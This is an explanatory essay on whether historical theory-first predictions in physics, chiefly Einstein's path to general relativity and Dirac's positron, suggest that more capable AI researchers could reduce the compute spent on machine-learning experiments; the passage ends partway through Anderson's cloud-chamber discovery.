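# Theory-first predictions in physics as a precedent for AI research with fewer experiments

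## What does the history of physics have to do with how many experiments AI research needs?

A theory-first prediction is derived from a theory before anyone has measured what it describes. The famous examples come from physics and usually include the bending of starlight by the sun, which follows from general relativity (Albert Einstein's theory of gravity); the positron, a positively charged counterpart of the electron; the Higgs boson, the particle of the field that gives other elementary particles their mass; and gravitational waves, ripples in space and time. In the usual telling, theorists predicted each of these before any experimenter observed it. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder counts six of ten major breakthroughs as led by theory and four by experiment in *good problems in foundations of physics*, a 2019 post on her blog Backreaction, though she admits that this sorting oversimplifies.

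People now cite these cases in arguments about artificial intelligence. AI companies have begun to hand AI research to their own systems. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic, a leading AI company, were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the difference, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). If AI systems end up doing all the thinking in this research, something else has to limit its speed. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) asks what that limit would be for science in general. For AI, the leading candidate is compute, the computing capacity available for training models and running experiments. AI companies often use a large part of their compute on experiments,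 according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). People who ask whether much abler researchers would need less compute usually turn to Einstein as a precedent, because he got a long way on few measurements.

### What an experiment in machine learning is

A neural network is a long formula that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and a large network has many billions of them. Before training they hold random values and the output is nonsense. The computer feeds the network some examples and calculates the loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs were. It then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply; this collection of slopes is the gradient. Then it shifts each parameter a little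 in the direction that lowers the loss, and starts again with new examples. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the step as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes.

Suppose a network had one parameter, θ, and its loss were (θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3. At θ = 1 the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4. A learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to 1.4, and the loss falls to 2.56. A learning rate of 1.1 moves θ to 5.4, where the loss is 5.76, and every later step lands further from 3. With one parameter, we can calculate in advance which learning rates are safe, but with billions of parameters and a loss that depends on a large, messy dataset, researchers mostly find out by trying. The learning rate and the width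 of the network are two of many hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts.

A machine learning experiment is usually a comparison. A researcher changes a hyperparameter, the network design, the data or the update rule, trains one network with the change and one without, and checks which ends with the lower loss or does better on some test. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes the general pattern as picking a direction in which to gather information, running the experiment, and then checking that the result makes sense. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value, and that they know the equations of training, whereas people who study most complex systems have to infer the equations from observation. Even so, by the same account, people still train networks with methods that the field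 found "largely through trial and error rather than first principles".

### Whether better thinking can stand in for compute

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, states the sceptical view well in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), though he does not hold it. A software intelligence explosion is AI improving its own algorithms faster and faster on the same hardware. "ML is empirical," his sceptic says. People learn what works by running experiments, because they cannot work it out by reasoning alone, and experiments take compute. Better planning saves some compute, but past a certain point it doesn't help to have more AI researchers writing code for the next test. The sceptic also expects progress to slow down on a fixed supply of compute, because the easy ideas are found first and each new one takes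 more experiments than the last.

Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), although some interviewees saw it as an engineering problem that more scaling would solve. Researchers could save compute by running smaller experiments, but these may reveal little about what works at the size of the largest models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises this concern and describes the evidence on compute as mixed.

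Davidson replies that research depends on experiments, not on compute as such, and that when algorithms become twice as efficient the same chips can run twice as many experiments. The sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, say those that use 1% of a company's compute. Davidson responds that over the past ten years the largest runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments that anyone could run fell, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a fair objection to the idea that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck. It is weaker against the sceptic's main point, which is about fixed compute, because the world's total compute grew throughout that decade.

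The recent speed-up has only partly settled the argument. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson thinks that a doubling of pace without a visible compute bottleneck rules out the strongest sceptical positions, but that bottlenecks could still slow progress later. Karthik Tadepalli, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), doubts that the speed-up rules those positions out. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and when Tadepalli accounts for these purchases, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half.

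Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned about the dangers of superhuman AI, make the fullest case on the other side. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they concede that very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results. They compare this to a shopping trip with two hours on horseback and one in the shop, where a car would shorten only the ride. But they think a better thinker could also reduce the time spent on experiments. It may notice that old observations already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It may run many rough tests at once instead of one careful one, or combine several questions in a single experiment and untangle the messy data afterwards. It may build a device that does the experiments faster, or skip the test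 and build something that works whichever of its ten best guesses turns out right.

They also compare programmers with the builders of space probes. Programmers try things constantly because a failed attempt does almost no harm, while probe builders get only one launch, so they think for a long time and get most of it right on paper. The comparison is apt, but probe builders can trust their calculations because the mechanics behind them is thoroughly tested. Machine learning lacks such a theory, and Simon and colleagues say that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning.

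Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein to argue that sometimes "the data you already have is enough". Astronomers first tested general relativity on new data at the solar eclipse of 1919, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the wait did science no harm, because the theory already accounted for a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. They put the wait at eight years, but it was under four, since Einstein finished the theory in 1915. Yudkowsky had gone further in his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, arguing that even Einstein used evidence very wastefully, and that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame.

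Physics also provides an example for the opposite argument. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that particle physicists today have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

### Old evidence, new evidence and contradictions on paper

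Mercury's orbit was an anomaly, a measurement that the accepted theory of the time did not explain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change*, the historian Thomas Kuhn held that some mismatch between theory and measurement always exists. In his account, scientists set many anomalies aside or resolve them within the old theory, and only a few are severe enough to put the theory itself in doubt. Machine learning has anomalies too. Very large networks learn better, and perform better on examples outside their training data, than the classical theory of learning can explain.

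A consistency problem is a conflict between two accepted theories, or within one, that can be found without new measurements. Hossenfelder's example in *Looking in the Wrong Places*, on the website Edge, is the conflict between special relativity, which allows no influence to travel faster than light, and Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance. She argues in her blog post that theorists who followed mathematical beauty succeeded when there was an underlying consistency problem and failed otherwise, though she grants that this is clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. If she is right, the precedent applies to AI only to the extent that machine learning has theories precise enough to contradict one another.

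Accommodation is when a theory explains data that people already had when they made the theory. Confirmation is when a later measurement agrees with a theory's prediction and could have disagreed. General relativity accommodated Mercury's orbit, and measurements during the eclipse confirmed the theory. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether confirmation counts for more, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the debate. William Whewell thought a theory could not correctly predict something surprising by luck. John Stuart Mill thought such successes were suited to impressing the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". Yudkowsky and Soares side with Mill and Keynes. They see the rule that only new observations count as a crutch for scientists prone to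 hindsight bias and cheating.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher shows what the rule is good for. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Both end up with the same list, yet almost anyone would trust the second person's last prediction more, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method. So a reasoner with a proven record might well do without the eclipse. A new AI system has no such record until somebody runs new experiments to check its predictions.

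### Four jobs an experiment can do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists many roles for experiment, from testing theories and hinting at their mathematical form to exploring something because it looks interesting. Four roles matter for the dispute about compute: suggesting a hypothesis, choosing between hypotheses, measuring a constant that the theory leaves open, and revealing something that nobody had thought to ask about. The claim that insight replaces experiment means something different for each role, so later sections use this division.

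Suggesting a hypothesis is the least demanding task for a thinker. The claim is that someone can find the right candidate without new observations, either from existing ones or from a consistency problem. Yudkowsky's webcam example is of this kind, since he says only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses "under direct consideration", perhaps behind Newton's. In AI research, this may save few experiments. Two of the researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected AI systems to easily generate many ideas, and thought the hard part would be telling the good ones from the bad.

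To choose between hypotheses without a new experiment, a researcher has to show that the rivals contradict known data or themselves. Amodei's particle physicists can't do this. Neither can a researcher with two update rules that work equally well on small networks, when only one of them will work well on a large one. Companies presumably use much of their experimental compute on choices like that.

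Some theories fix the form of a law but not the values of its constants. The existing theory of elementary particles, for example, can't predict their masses, and Hossenfelder sees nothing wrong with their "just being what they are". A deeper theory might predict them, but without one, physicists have to measure them. Similarly, scaling laws in machine learning relate loss to model size, data or compute, but researchers have to fit the constants to training runs. Insight can at least reduce the compute that measurement takes. For example, Simon and colleagues cite methods for finding good hyperparameters on a small model and carrying them over to a large one.

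Experiments are hardest to replace with reasoning when they reveal something unexpected, because nobody tries to answer a question that hasn't occurred to them. Researchers discovered in practice that very large networks work well, although classical theory gave them no reason to expect it. Davidson mentions a similar possibility, that much progress may depend on algorithms that only emerge at larger scales of training, which researchers with a fixed supply of compute might never find. A more capable researcher could recognise a surprise sooner, or find one in old records that everyone else had missed, but somebody must first have run the experiment that produced it.

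## How much evidence did Einstein use to reach general relativity?

Einstein took eight years, from 1907 to November 1915, to develop his first idea about gravity into the equations of general relativity. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky describes those years as a long chain of armchair reasoning, which Einstein completed "without making any mistakes that would have required further experimental evidence" to put him back on track. On this account, Einstein used the anomaly in Mercury's orbit only at the end, to verify his answer. Historians can check this claim because many of Einstein's notebooks, letters and scratch calculations survive. He made many mistakes, and identifying what corrected them takes some care.

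### A conflict on paper and an old observation

In 1907, Einstein was writing a review article that fitted the existing branches of physics to special relativity. According to *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* (Norton, 2020), gravity was the only one he had trouble fitting. Newton's gravity acts instantaneously, which conflicts with special relativity, and this conflict was Hossenfelder's example of a consistency problem.

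Einstein tried the obvious remedy of adjusting Newton's law of gravity just enough to satisfy special relativity. He found that a body's downward acceleration then depended on its sideways speed and its internal energy. A ball thrown horizontally from a tower would fall at a slightly different rate from a dropped ball. The difference was too small to measure with thrown balls, but Einstein distrusted the result because it conflicted with a fact known since Galileo and Newton, that all bodies fall with the same acceleration.

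A body's inertial mass measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. If all bodies fall alike, the two must be equal. Around 1890 the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös tested this by hanging different materials from the two ends of a beam suspended by a thin fibre. The Earth's gravity pulls on each material in proportion to its gravitational mass, while the outward push from the Earth's rotation depends on its inertial mass. If the ratio of the two masses differed between the materials, the beam would turn. Eötvös saw no turning, which showed that the ratios were equal to within about one part in 20 million.

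Norton thinks the most significant empirical result behind general relativity was perhaps that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. He contrasts this with 1905, when Einstein arrived at special relativity and the light quantum by working out how to interpret a wealth of nineteenth-century data on electricity, magnetism and heat radiation. There was no comparable stock of unexplained results for gravity.

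Einstein made progress by imagining a box accelerating through empty space. If someone inside lets go of several objects at the same height, the floor reaches them all at the same moment, so they appear to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of. Einstein assumed that no physical process could distinguish this box from one standing still in a uniform gravitational field. This principle of equivalence went well beyond the evidence, because it also covered light and clocks, and Eötvös had compared only the weights of ordinary materials. It was very useful because Einstein could work out the effects of acceleration and then attribute the same effects to gravity. He concluded that gravity slows clocks and, in 1911, that starlight passing the sun should bend by an amount astronomers could hope to detect.

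In 1912 Einstein extended these results to a full theory of unchanging gravitational fields. He soon found his first serious error on the way to the final theory by calculation: the 1912 theory violated the conservation of momentum. He was reluctant to make the correction because it meant that the principle of equivalence held only in infinitely small regions, and he wrote that he took the step "with difficulty".

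### What the equations had to satisfy

By then Einstein was treating gravity as part of the geometry of space and time. The metric tensor describes this geometry with ten numbers at every point, which convert differences in coordinates into real distances and durations. He still lacked the field equations, which relate the metric to the matter present. In the summer of 1912 he asked his old classmate Marcel Grossmann, now a mathematics professor in Zurich, whether a suitable geometry existed. According to Weinstein (2023), in *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?*, Grossmann came back the next day with the work of Bernhard Riemann.

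The field equations had to meet several demands:

| Requirement | What it meant for the equations | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Newtonian limit | For weak, unchanging gravity they had to reduce to Newton's law | Empirical: two centuries of astronomy supported Newton's law |
| Conservation of energy and momentum | Matter and gravity together could neither gain nor lose either | Empirical in origin, though Einstein treated it as beyond challenge |
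| Equal fall | All bodies had to fall alike | Empirical: Galileo, Newton, Eötvös |
| Special relativity | Without gravity they had to give back the theory of 1905 | Indirectly empirical, through experiments on electricity and magnetism |
| Equivalence | Uniform acceleration had to count as a gravitational field | An extrapolation from equal fall |
| Relativity of all motion | They had to hold for accelerating and rotating observers too | Philosophical |

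Einstein equated the last requirement with general covariance, meaning that the equations keep the same form in any coordinates. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, use maps to explain why this was a mistake. The shortest route between two cities is a curve on some maps and a straight line on others, but changing the map doesn't make every route the shortest. Likewise, writing equations in arbitrary coordinates doesn't make all states of motion equivalent. So one of the main goals that guided Einstein was one that no theory of this kind could reach.

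Mercury is not in the table, although Einstein had it in mind from the start. In a letter of December 1907, he wrote that he hoped a new theory of gravity would explain its orbit. Mercury then does not appear in his published papers or surviving correspondence until late 1915, according to the Einstein Papers Project's *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury*.

### The equations Einstein set aside

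Einstein's research notes from the winter of 1912–13, known as the Zurich notebook, contain a page with Grossmann's name at the top. On it Einstein wrote the Ricci tensor, a measure of curvature that mathematicians had derived from Riemann's work. He split it into two parts and labelled one of them the "probable gravitation tensor". He gave up the field equations with this part on the left-hand side, but published them almost three years later, on 4 November 1915, in the first of the four papers that completed general relativity.

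Janssen and Renn trace the decision to a misunderstanding about coordinates. To recover Newton's law from such general equations, a physicist picks coordinates in which the unwanted terms vanish. Physicists today choose whichever coordinates suit the problem, but Einstein thought that one choice had to serve for every problem, so he took the shortened equations to be the actual theory. He also wanted to interpret the outward push that someone feels on a merry-go-round as gravity. For this to work, empty space as described from a rotating platform had to be a solution of the field equations. It was a solution of the full equations but not of the shortened ones.

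Einstein and Grossmann published a replacement in 1913. Historians call it the *Entwurf* theory, after the German word for "outline" or "draft" in the paper's title. It has all the basic mathematical elements of general relativity except the right field equations, and its own field equations hold only in some coordinate systems. In August 1913 Einstein found what looked like a proof that this was unavoidable. His "hole argument" was that generally covariant equations, which hold in all coordinate systems, cannot fix the metric in a region without matter. The argument was wrong, but it reassured him for two years.

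An arithmetic error gave Einstein further reassurance. The Entwurf equations also had to hold on the rotating platform, and he checked this, probably in June 1913. A correct calculation gives only three-quarters of the required term. Einstein misplaced some factors of 2, lost a minus sign, got the answer he wanted and wrote beside it that it was correct. Janssen and Renn (2021, *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*) suspect that wishful thinking caused the sign error. Einstein's friend Michele Besso, an engineer with a deep knowledge of physics, recorded warnings about this point in August 1913, but Einstein did not accept that the check had failed until September 1915.

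### Eighteen arcseconds out of forty-three

Besso had come to Zurich that June, and he and Einstein tested the new theory on Mercury. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point nearest the sun, moves slowly around the sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers observed about 45 more, give or take 5, which some had once attributed to an unseen planet, Vulcan.

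Einstein and Besso divided the work. Einstein found the sun's gravitational field by successive approximation, starting from empty space and adding ever smaller corrections. Besso derived an equation for Mercury's path through this field. Einstein integrated it to find the angle between the nearest and farthest points of the orbit, but he approximated so crudely that the effect disappeared, and Besso had to redo the step. Einstein then put in the numbers and got 1,821 arcseconds per century, more than three times the total motion that astronomers observe. He noted beside the result that he had checked it independently, but it was a hundred times too big. He had made the Earth's volume ten times too large, so the sun's mass, which he calculated from it, was also ten times too large, and the formula squares that mass. The correct figure was 18 arcseconds, less than half of what the theory needed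 to explain.

They looked for the remainder in other effects, but the sun's rotation contributed far too little, and in the wrong direction. Einstein kept the theory and said nothing about the 18 arcseconds. Janssen and Renn regard this as perfectly rational, since 1,800 arcseconds would have refuted the theory but 18 was merely disappointing. They add that if an error of more than half was no great problem, the later exact agreement looks less important. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (Weinstein, 2022) offers another reason for Einstein's patience. The rotation and Mercury calculations used the same method, so as long as he believed the rotation calculation had succeeded, he could hope that further terms would correct the Mercury result.

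### How the Entwurf theory collapsed

In the spring of 1915 the Italian mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita raised objections to the theory in letters to Einstein. Einstein defended it, and at one point told Levi-Civita that the exchange had left him more convinced than before. In September he repeated the rotation calculation and got it right. On 30 September he wrote to the astronomer Erwin Freundlich that he had found a blatant contradiction in the theory and had no doubt that its account of Mercury's motion suffered from the same fault. In October he found a gap in his proof that the theory's requirements led only to the Entwurf equations.

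Historians disagree about how much the failure on Mercury contributed to Einstein's decision to give up the theory. Einstein listed it among his reasons in letters to the physicists Arnold Sommerfeld and Hendrik Lorentz. Janssen has argued that the rotation problem was decisive, while Weinstein replies that Einstein saw the two problems as one. The dates support Janssen's view, because Einstein had known about the 18 arcseconds for more than two years and abandoned the theory only when the rotation check and the proof failed within weeks of each other. Mercury probably made the decision easier, but there is little sign that it prompted the decision.

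The four papers followed on consecutive Thursdays in November. Einstein was in a hurry, because the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem. In the first paper, on 4 November, he returned to the equations from the notebook:

Rᵢₘ = −κTᵢₘ

Here Rᵢₘ is the part of the Ricci tensor he had once called probable, Tᵢₘ describes the energy and momentum of matter, and κ is a constant that follows from Newton's constant of gravity. These equations hold in a broad class of coordinates but not in all. A week later he made them generally covariant by assuming that all matter consists of electromagnetic and gravitational fields, which Janssen and Renn call a high price to pay. The third paper, on 18 November, explained Mercury. In the fourth, on 25 November, he dropped the assumption about matter and added a term instead:

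Gᵢₘ = −κ(Tᵢₘ − ½gᵢₘT)

Gᵢₘ is now the whole Ricci tensor, gᵢₘ is the metric, and T is a single number that summarises Tᵢₘ. These are the field equations of general relativity.

Einstein explained Mercury's orbit a week before he reached the final equations, using the equations of the second paper. The result carried over unchanged because the term he added in the final equations makes no difference in the empty space around the sun. For the same reason, he could not have learned from Mercury's orbit that the term was missing. He was confident in the term because of a conservation argument that the energy of matter and the energy of gravity should enter the equations in the same way.

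The Mercury calculation did help Einstein reach general relativity. He had always expected that weak, unchanging gravity would leave space flat and affect only the part of the metric that concerns time. When he solved the new equations for the sun's field, he found that space was curved too. According to Janssen and Renn, this removed obstacles to adding the extra term. He learned this from the calculation itself, and the astronomers' figure of 45 arcseconds only gave him a reason to do it.

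### Forty-three arcseconds

In the paper of 18 November Einstein described a planet's orbit by the equation

(dx/dφ)² = 2A/B² + (α/B²)x − x² + αx³

where x is 1 divided by the planet's distance from the sun, φ is the angle it has travelled, and A and B are constants that depend on the orbit. The quantity α equals 2GM/c², where G is Newton's constant, M the sun's mass and c the speed of light. Only the last term, αx³, is new. Without it the planet sweeps out exactly 180 degrees between its nearest and farthest points, so the ellipse closes and the perihelion stays put. With it the planet sweeps out slightly more, and in each full orbit the perihelion moves forward by

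ε = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

in radians, where a is half the long axis of the ellipse and e its eccentricity, a measure of how stretched it is.

For the sun, GM/c² is about 1.477 kilometres, so 6πGM/c² is 27.8 kilometres. Mercury's orbit has a semi-major axis a of 57.9 million kilometres and an eccentricity e of 0.2056, so a(1 − e²) is 55.5 million kilometres. Dividing the first result by the second shows that the perihelion advances by about 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, or roughly a tenth of an arcsecond. Mercury orbits the sun every 87.97 days, about 415 times a century, so the advance adds up to 43 arcseconds per century.

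This formula had no adjustable parameters. Astronomers had measured the orbit and the sun's mass, physicists had measured the speed of light, and κ was fixed by requiring weak gravity to obey Newton's law. Under the Entwurf theory, the factor of 6π becomes 2.5π, which gave the disappointing 18 arcseconds. Einstein later said that the general relativity result had given him heart palpitations.

The paper also reports two figures that fit the theory badly. Astronomers had found unexplained advances of 11 arcseconds for the Earth and 9 for Mars, but the formula gives 4 and 1. Einstein pointed out that both orbits are so nearly circular that the perihelion is hard to locate, and concluded from the error margins that observers had clearly established the effect only for Mercury. This was reasonable, and the new theory was right, but it took judgement to decide which numbers to take seriously.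 Two years earlier, he had judged it acceptable to keep a theory that gave only 18 arcseconds for Mercury.

Hilbert congratulated Einstein on the speed of the calculation. Einstein did not tell him that he and Besso had done much the same calculation in 1913.

### A prediction at half its true size

The 1911 prediction of light bending had a similar flaw. Einstein derived it directly from the principle of equivalence, which gave him the effect of gravity on time but not its effect on space. Light passing at a distance Δ from the sun's centre should then bend by α/Δ. He put this at about 0.85 arcseconds for a ray that grazes the sun's edge, and the Entwurf theory gave the same answer. The paper on Mercury adds an equal contribution from the curvature of space, which doubles the prediction to 2α/Δ, or 1.7 arcseconds.

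So for four years Einstein's published prediction was wrong by a factor of two. To test it, astronomers had to compare the positions of stars near the sun during a total eclipse. Rain spoiled an attempt in Brazil in 1912, and cloud and the outbreak of war prevented measurements in Russia in 1914. A reader commenting on *[SEQ RERUN] Einstein’s Speed*, a 2012 discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, points out that a successful measurement in those years would have contradicted the published prediction. Einstein had already corrected it by the time astronomers obtained usable photographs in 1919.

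An earlier measurement near 1.7 arcseconds would have shown Einstein that something was missing and might have led him to curved space sooner, but it might also have convinced other physicists that his whole approach had failed. Either way, he published a confident prediction based on a beautiful principle, and he could not tell from the principle alone that it covered only half the effect.

### Did he need experiments to correct him?

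Yudkowsky's sentence is fairly accurate if taken literally. No new measurement between 1907 and 1915 led Einstein to correct a mistake. He found by calculation that his 1912 theory violated the conservation of momentum, and he found the failure with rotation by redoing his own calculations. The correct value for light bending was a by-product of his new equations. Even the Mercury anomaly had been known for more than half a century when he explained it.

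The description around the sentence is less accurate. Einstein used Mercury before he reached the final theory. He tested the Entwurf theory on it in 1913 and later cited the failure as a reason to drop that theory. A reader made roughly this objection in the essay's comments, and Yudkowsky appears to have replied "Correction accepted", adding that Einstein was nowhere near a perfect reasoner. Yudkowsky also writes that after learning the mathematics, Einstein wrote down the simplest theory with the properties he wanted, but Einstein wrote down something very close to it, rejected it, and defended a worse theory for more than two years.

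The simpler account, in which mathematics led Einstein to the theory, comes from Einstein himself. In later life he insisted that nobody could have found the equations except through the formal principle of general covariance, which Janssen and Renn call highly misleading. Norton (2000) reports in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas* that Einstein also came to believe he had lost three years by neglecting mathematical simplicity. The papers from the time show him using physics and mathematics together. Janssen and Renn find no conclusive evidence about which led him back to the notebook equations in 1915. They argue that he needed both the mathematics, to make the equations general enough, and the physics, to show that they conserved energy and momentum.

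Yudkowsky's explanation of how so little data could be enough is better supported. He thinks Einstein learned from the other laws of physics what a law tends to look like, which left far fewer candidates for the law of gravity. Einstein did build the Entwurf theory on a detailed analogy with electromagnetism, and most of that structure survived into the final theory. But the analogy also led him to a mistake. An electric field is the slope of a single quantity, the potential, so he defined the gravitational field as the slope of the metric. In November 1915 he called this a "fateful prejudice" and replaced it with a combination of three such slopes, a change he described to Sommerfeld as the key to the solution.

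Einstein spent little of his time on general relativity waiting for data. He lost more than two years to an elementary confusion about coordinates, a faulty proof and a few wrong factors in a calculation. A more careful reasoner with the same evidence could plausibly have finished in 1913. This may be the most useful part of the history for the argument about AI, because it supports the view that better thinking can replace a good deal of experiment, at least in a field where much of the relevant evidence already exists.

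The choice between rival theories is a harder case for them. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that was simpler than Einstein's, agreed with special relativity and made inertial and gravitational mass equal, so it solved the problem Einstein had started from in 1907. It predicted no bending of light, but astronomers had not yet been able to measure that. Besso's calculations showed that it failed to explain Mercury's orbit, but so did Einstein's theory at the time, the Entwurf. Weinstein concludes that nobody could have decided between the two theories from the evidence. Einstein preferred his own because Nordström's did not satisfy Ernst Mach's idea that a body's inertia comes from its interaction with all the other matter in the universe. The Entwurf theory did not satisfy it either, and Einstein eventually gave up Mach's idea. The first observation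 to favour Einstein's side was Mercury's 43 arcseconds, and by then he had changed his equations.

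## Did the positron and the Higgs boson come before the evidence?

The positron and the Higgs boson fit the popular idea of prediction better than Mercury's orbit does, because nobody had reported either particle when theorists first described it. Paul Dirac described the positron in May 1931, and Carl Anderson photographed one at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) fifteen months later. Peter Higgs and others published the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider found the particle 48 years later. Both theories relied on many earlier measurements, however, and only the Higgs theory helped experimenters find its particle.

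### The equation Dirac wanted

The quantum mechanics of the mid-1920s gave the energy levels of atoms, but it ignored special relativity and treated the electron as a point charge. Dirac (1928), *The Quantum Theory of the Electron*, starts from the observation that an electron in an atom has twice as many states as this theory allowed. Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck had already suggested, as a remedy, that every electron spins with half a quantum of angular momentum and acts as a tiny magnet. With this assumption, physicists could also account for fine structure, the splitting of spectral lines into close groups. Dirac wanted to know why electrons should behave like this, and suspected that the answer lay in the theory's conflict with relativity.

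Special relativity relates a particle's energy E to its momentum p and mass m by E² = p² + m², in units where the speed of light is 1. Oskar Klein and Walter Gordon had turned this into a wave equation, but it contains the square of the energy, and so the wave function at one moment does not determine the wave function later. Dirac insisted that it should, because physicists could then calculate probabilities for any measurable quantity and not just for position. He needed an equation with E to the first power. With only one dimension of space, it would look like this:

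E = αp + βm

Squaring it gives

E² = α²p² + β²m² + (αβ + βα)pm

This agrees with relativity if α² = 1, β² = 1 and αβ + βα = 0. No ordinary numbers meet all three conditions. Matrices, which are square tables of numbers, can meet them because the product of two matrices can depend on their order. One solution is an α with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and a β with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). In three dimensions Dirac needed four such matrices, each with four rows and four columns, which he built from the smaller ones Wolfgang Pauli had introduced to describe spin.

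The wave function then has four parts instead of one. Two of them correspond to the two directions of spin, so the doubled states follow without a separate assumption. When Dirac added an electromagnetic field, an extra magnetic term appeared, of exactly the size Goudsmit and Uhlenbeck had assumed. This was accommodation, like Einstein's calculation of Mercury's orbit, and both were impressive because neither physicist had a free parameter to adjust.

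The other two parts caused trouble because they brought in solutions with negative energy. In the one-dimensional version, αp + βm is the matrix with rows (m, p) and (p, −m), and its allowed energies are ±√(p² + m²), so every positive-energy state has a negative-energy counterpart. Before quantum mechanics, physicists could discard the negative solutions because a particle whose energy changes smoothly can never cross the gap between +m and −m, but a quantum particle can jump across it. Dirac knew this in 1928, and noted that such a jump would look like an electron suddenly reversing its charge, which nobody had seen. He rejected half the solutions anyway and called the theory an approximation.

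The Klein–Gordon equation had negative energies too, but physicists thought too little of that equation to study them carefully (Cretu, 2019, *Diagnosing Disagreements*). Dirac's equation was too successful for physicists to neglect its negative energies. Klein and Yoshio Nishina had also used the equation to calculate how gamma rays scatter from electrons, and their formula depended on the negative-energy states.

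### From protons to anti-electrons

In December 1929 Dirac proposed that electrons already occupy nearly all the negative-energy states. Pauli's exclusion principle allows only one electron in each state, so ordinary electrons cannot fall into the filled ones. An empty state, or "hole", would behave like a particle with positive energy and positive charge, and Dirac identified the holes with protons. All matter would then consist of a single kind of particle. Richard Feynman thinks physicists of the time also strongly wanted to avoid inventing new particles (Cowan 1982, *The Picture That Was Not Reversed*). A proton is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and Dirac hoped that interactions among the negative-energy electrons would somehow explain the difference.

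The proposal lasted less than eighteen months. Robert Oppenheimer, Igor Tamm and Dirac himself calculated that electrons and holes would annihilate each other far too quickly for ordinary atoms to survive. Hermann Weyl showed that a hole must have exactly the electron's mass. These calculations required no new experiment, but they counted against the idea that holes were protons only because physicists already knew that protons are much heavier than electrons and that matter is stable.

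In *Quantised Singularities in the Electromagnetic Field*, Dirac (1931) accepted the objections. He wrote that a hole would be "a new kind of particle, unknown to experimental physics", with the mass of an electron and the opposite charge, and called it the anti-electron. He did not expect to find any in nature, because each would soon meet an electron and vanish. Two gamma rays of at least half a million electronvolts each could produce one by colliding, but the gamma-ray sources of the day were much too weak for anyone to observe this. Dirac thus explained why nobody had seen the particle, and gave experimenters little encouragement to look for it.

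These remarks come in the introduction to a paper mainly about magnetic poles. Dirac thought it might be "beyond the power of human intelligence" to reach the next fundamental ideas by working directly from the data. He recommended improving the mathematics first and looking for its physical meaning afterwards. The rest of the paper applies this method to electric charge and concludes that isolated magnetic poles could exist, with a strength that he calculated. Nobody has confirmed that they do. The same method led him to describe the positron and to remark that protons presumably have antiparticles too. Experimenters later found both particles, the antiproton in 1955.

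### A track in a cloud chamber

Anderson was measuring the energies of cosmic rays, fast particles that arrive from space. He used a cloud chamber, in which droplets form along the path of a charged particle, and put it inside a powerful magnet. The magnetic field bends the paths of positive and negative particles in opposite directions, and the bend is sharper for particles with less momentum. An observer can tell the sign of the charge from the bend only if they know which way the particle was travelling.

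Anderson expected to see electrons and found about as many positive tracks as negative ones. Many of the slow positive particles left tracks too thin for protons. Anderson recalls in *Unraveling the Particle Content of Cosmic Rays* that he first took them for electrons moving upwards. Robert Millikan, who had set him the project, replied that cosmic rays come down, so the particles had to be protons. A lead plate across the chamber could show which way a particle was moving, because it loses energy in the lead and curves more sharply when it comes out.

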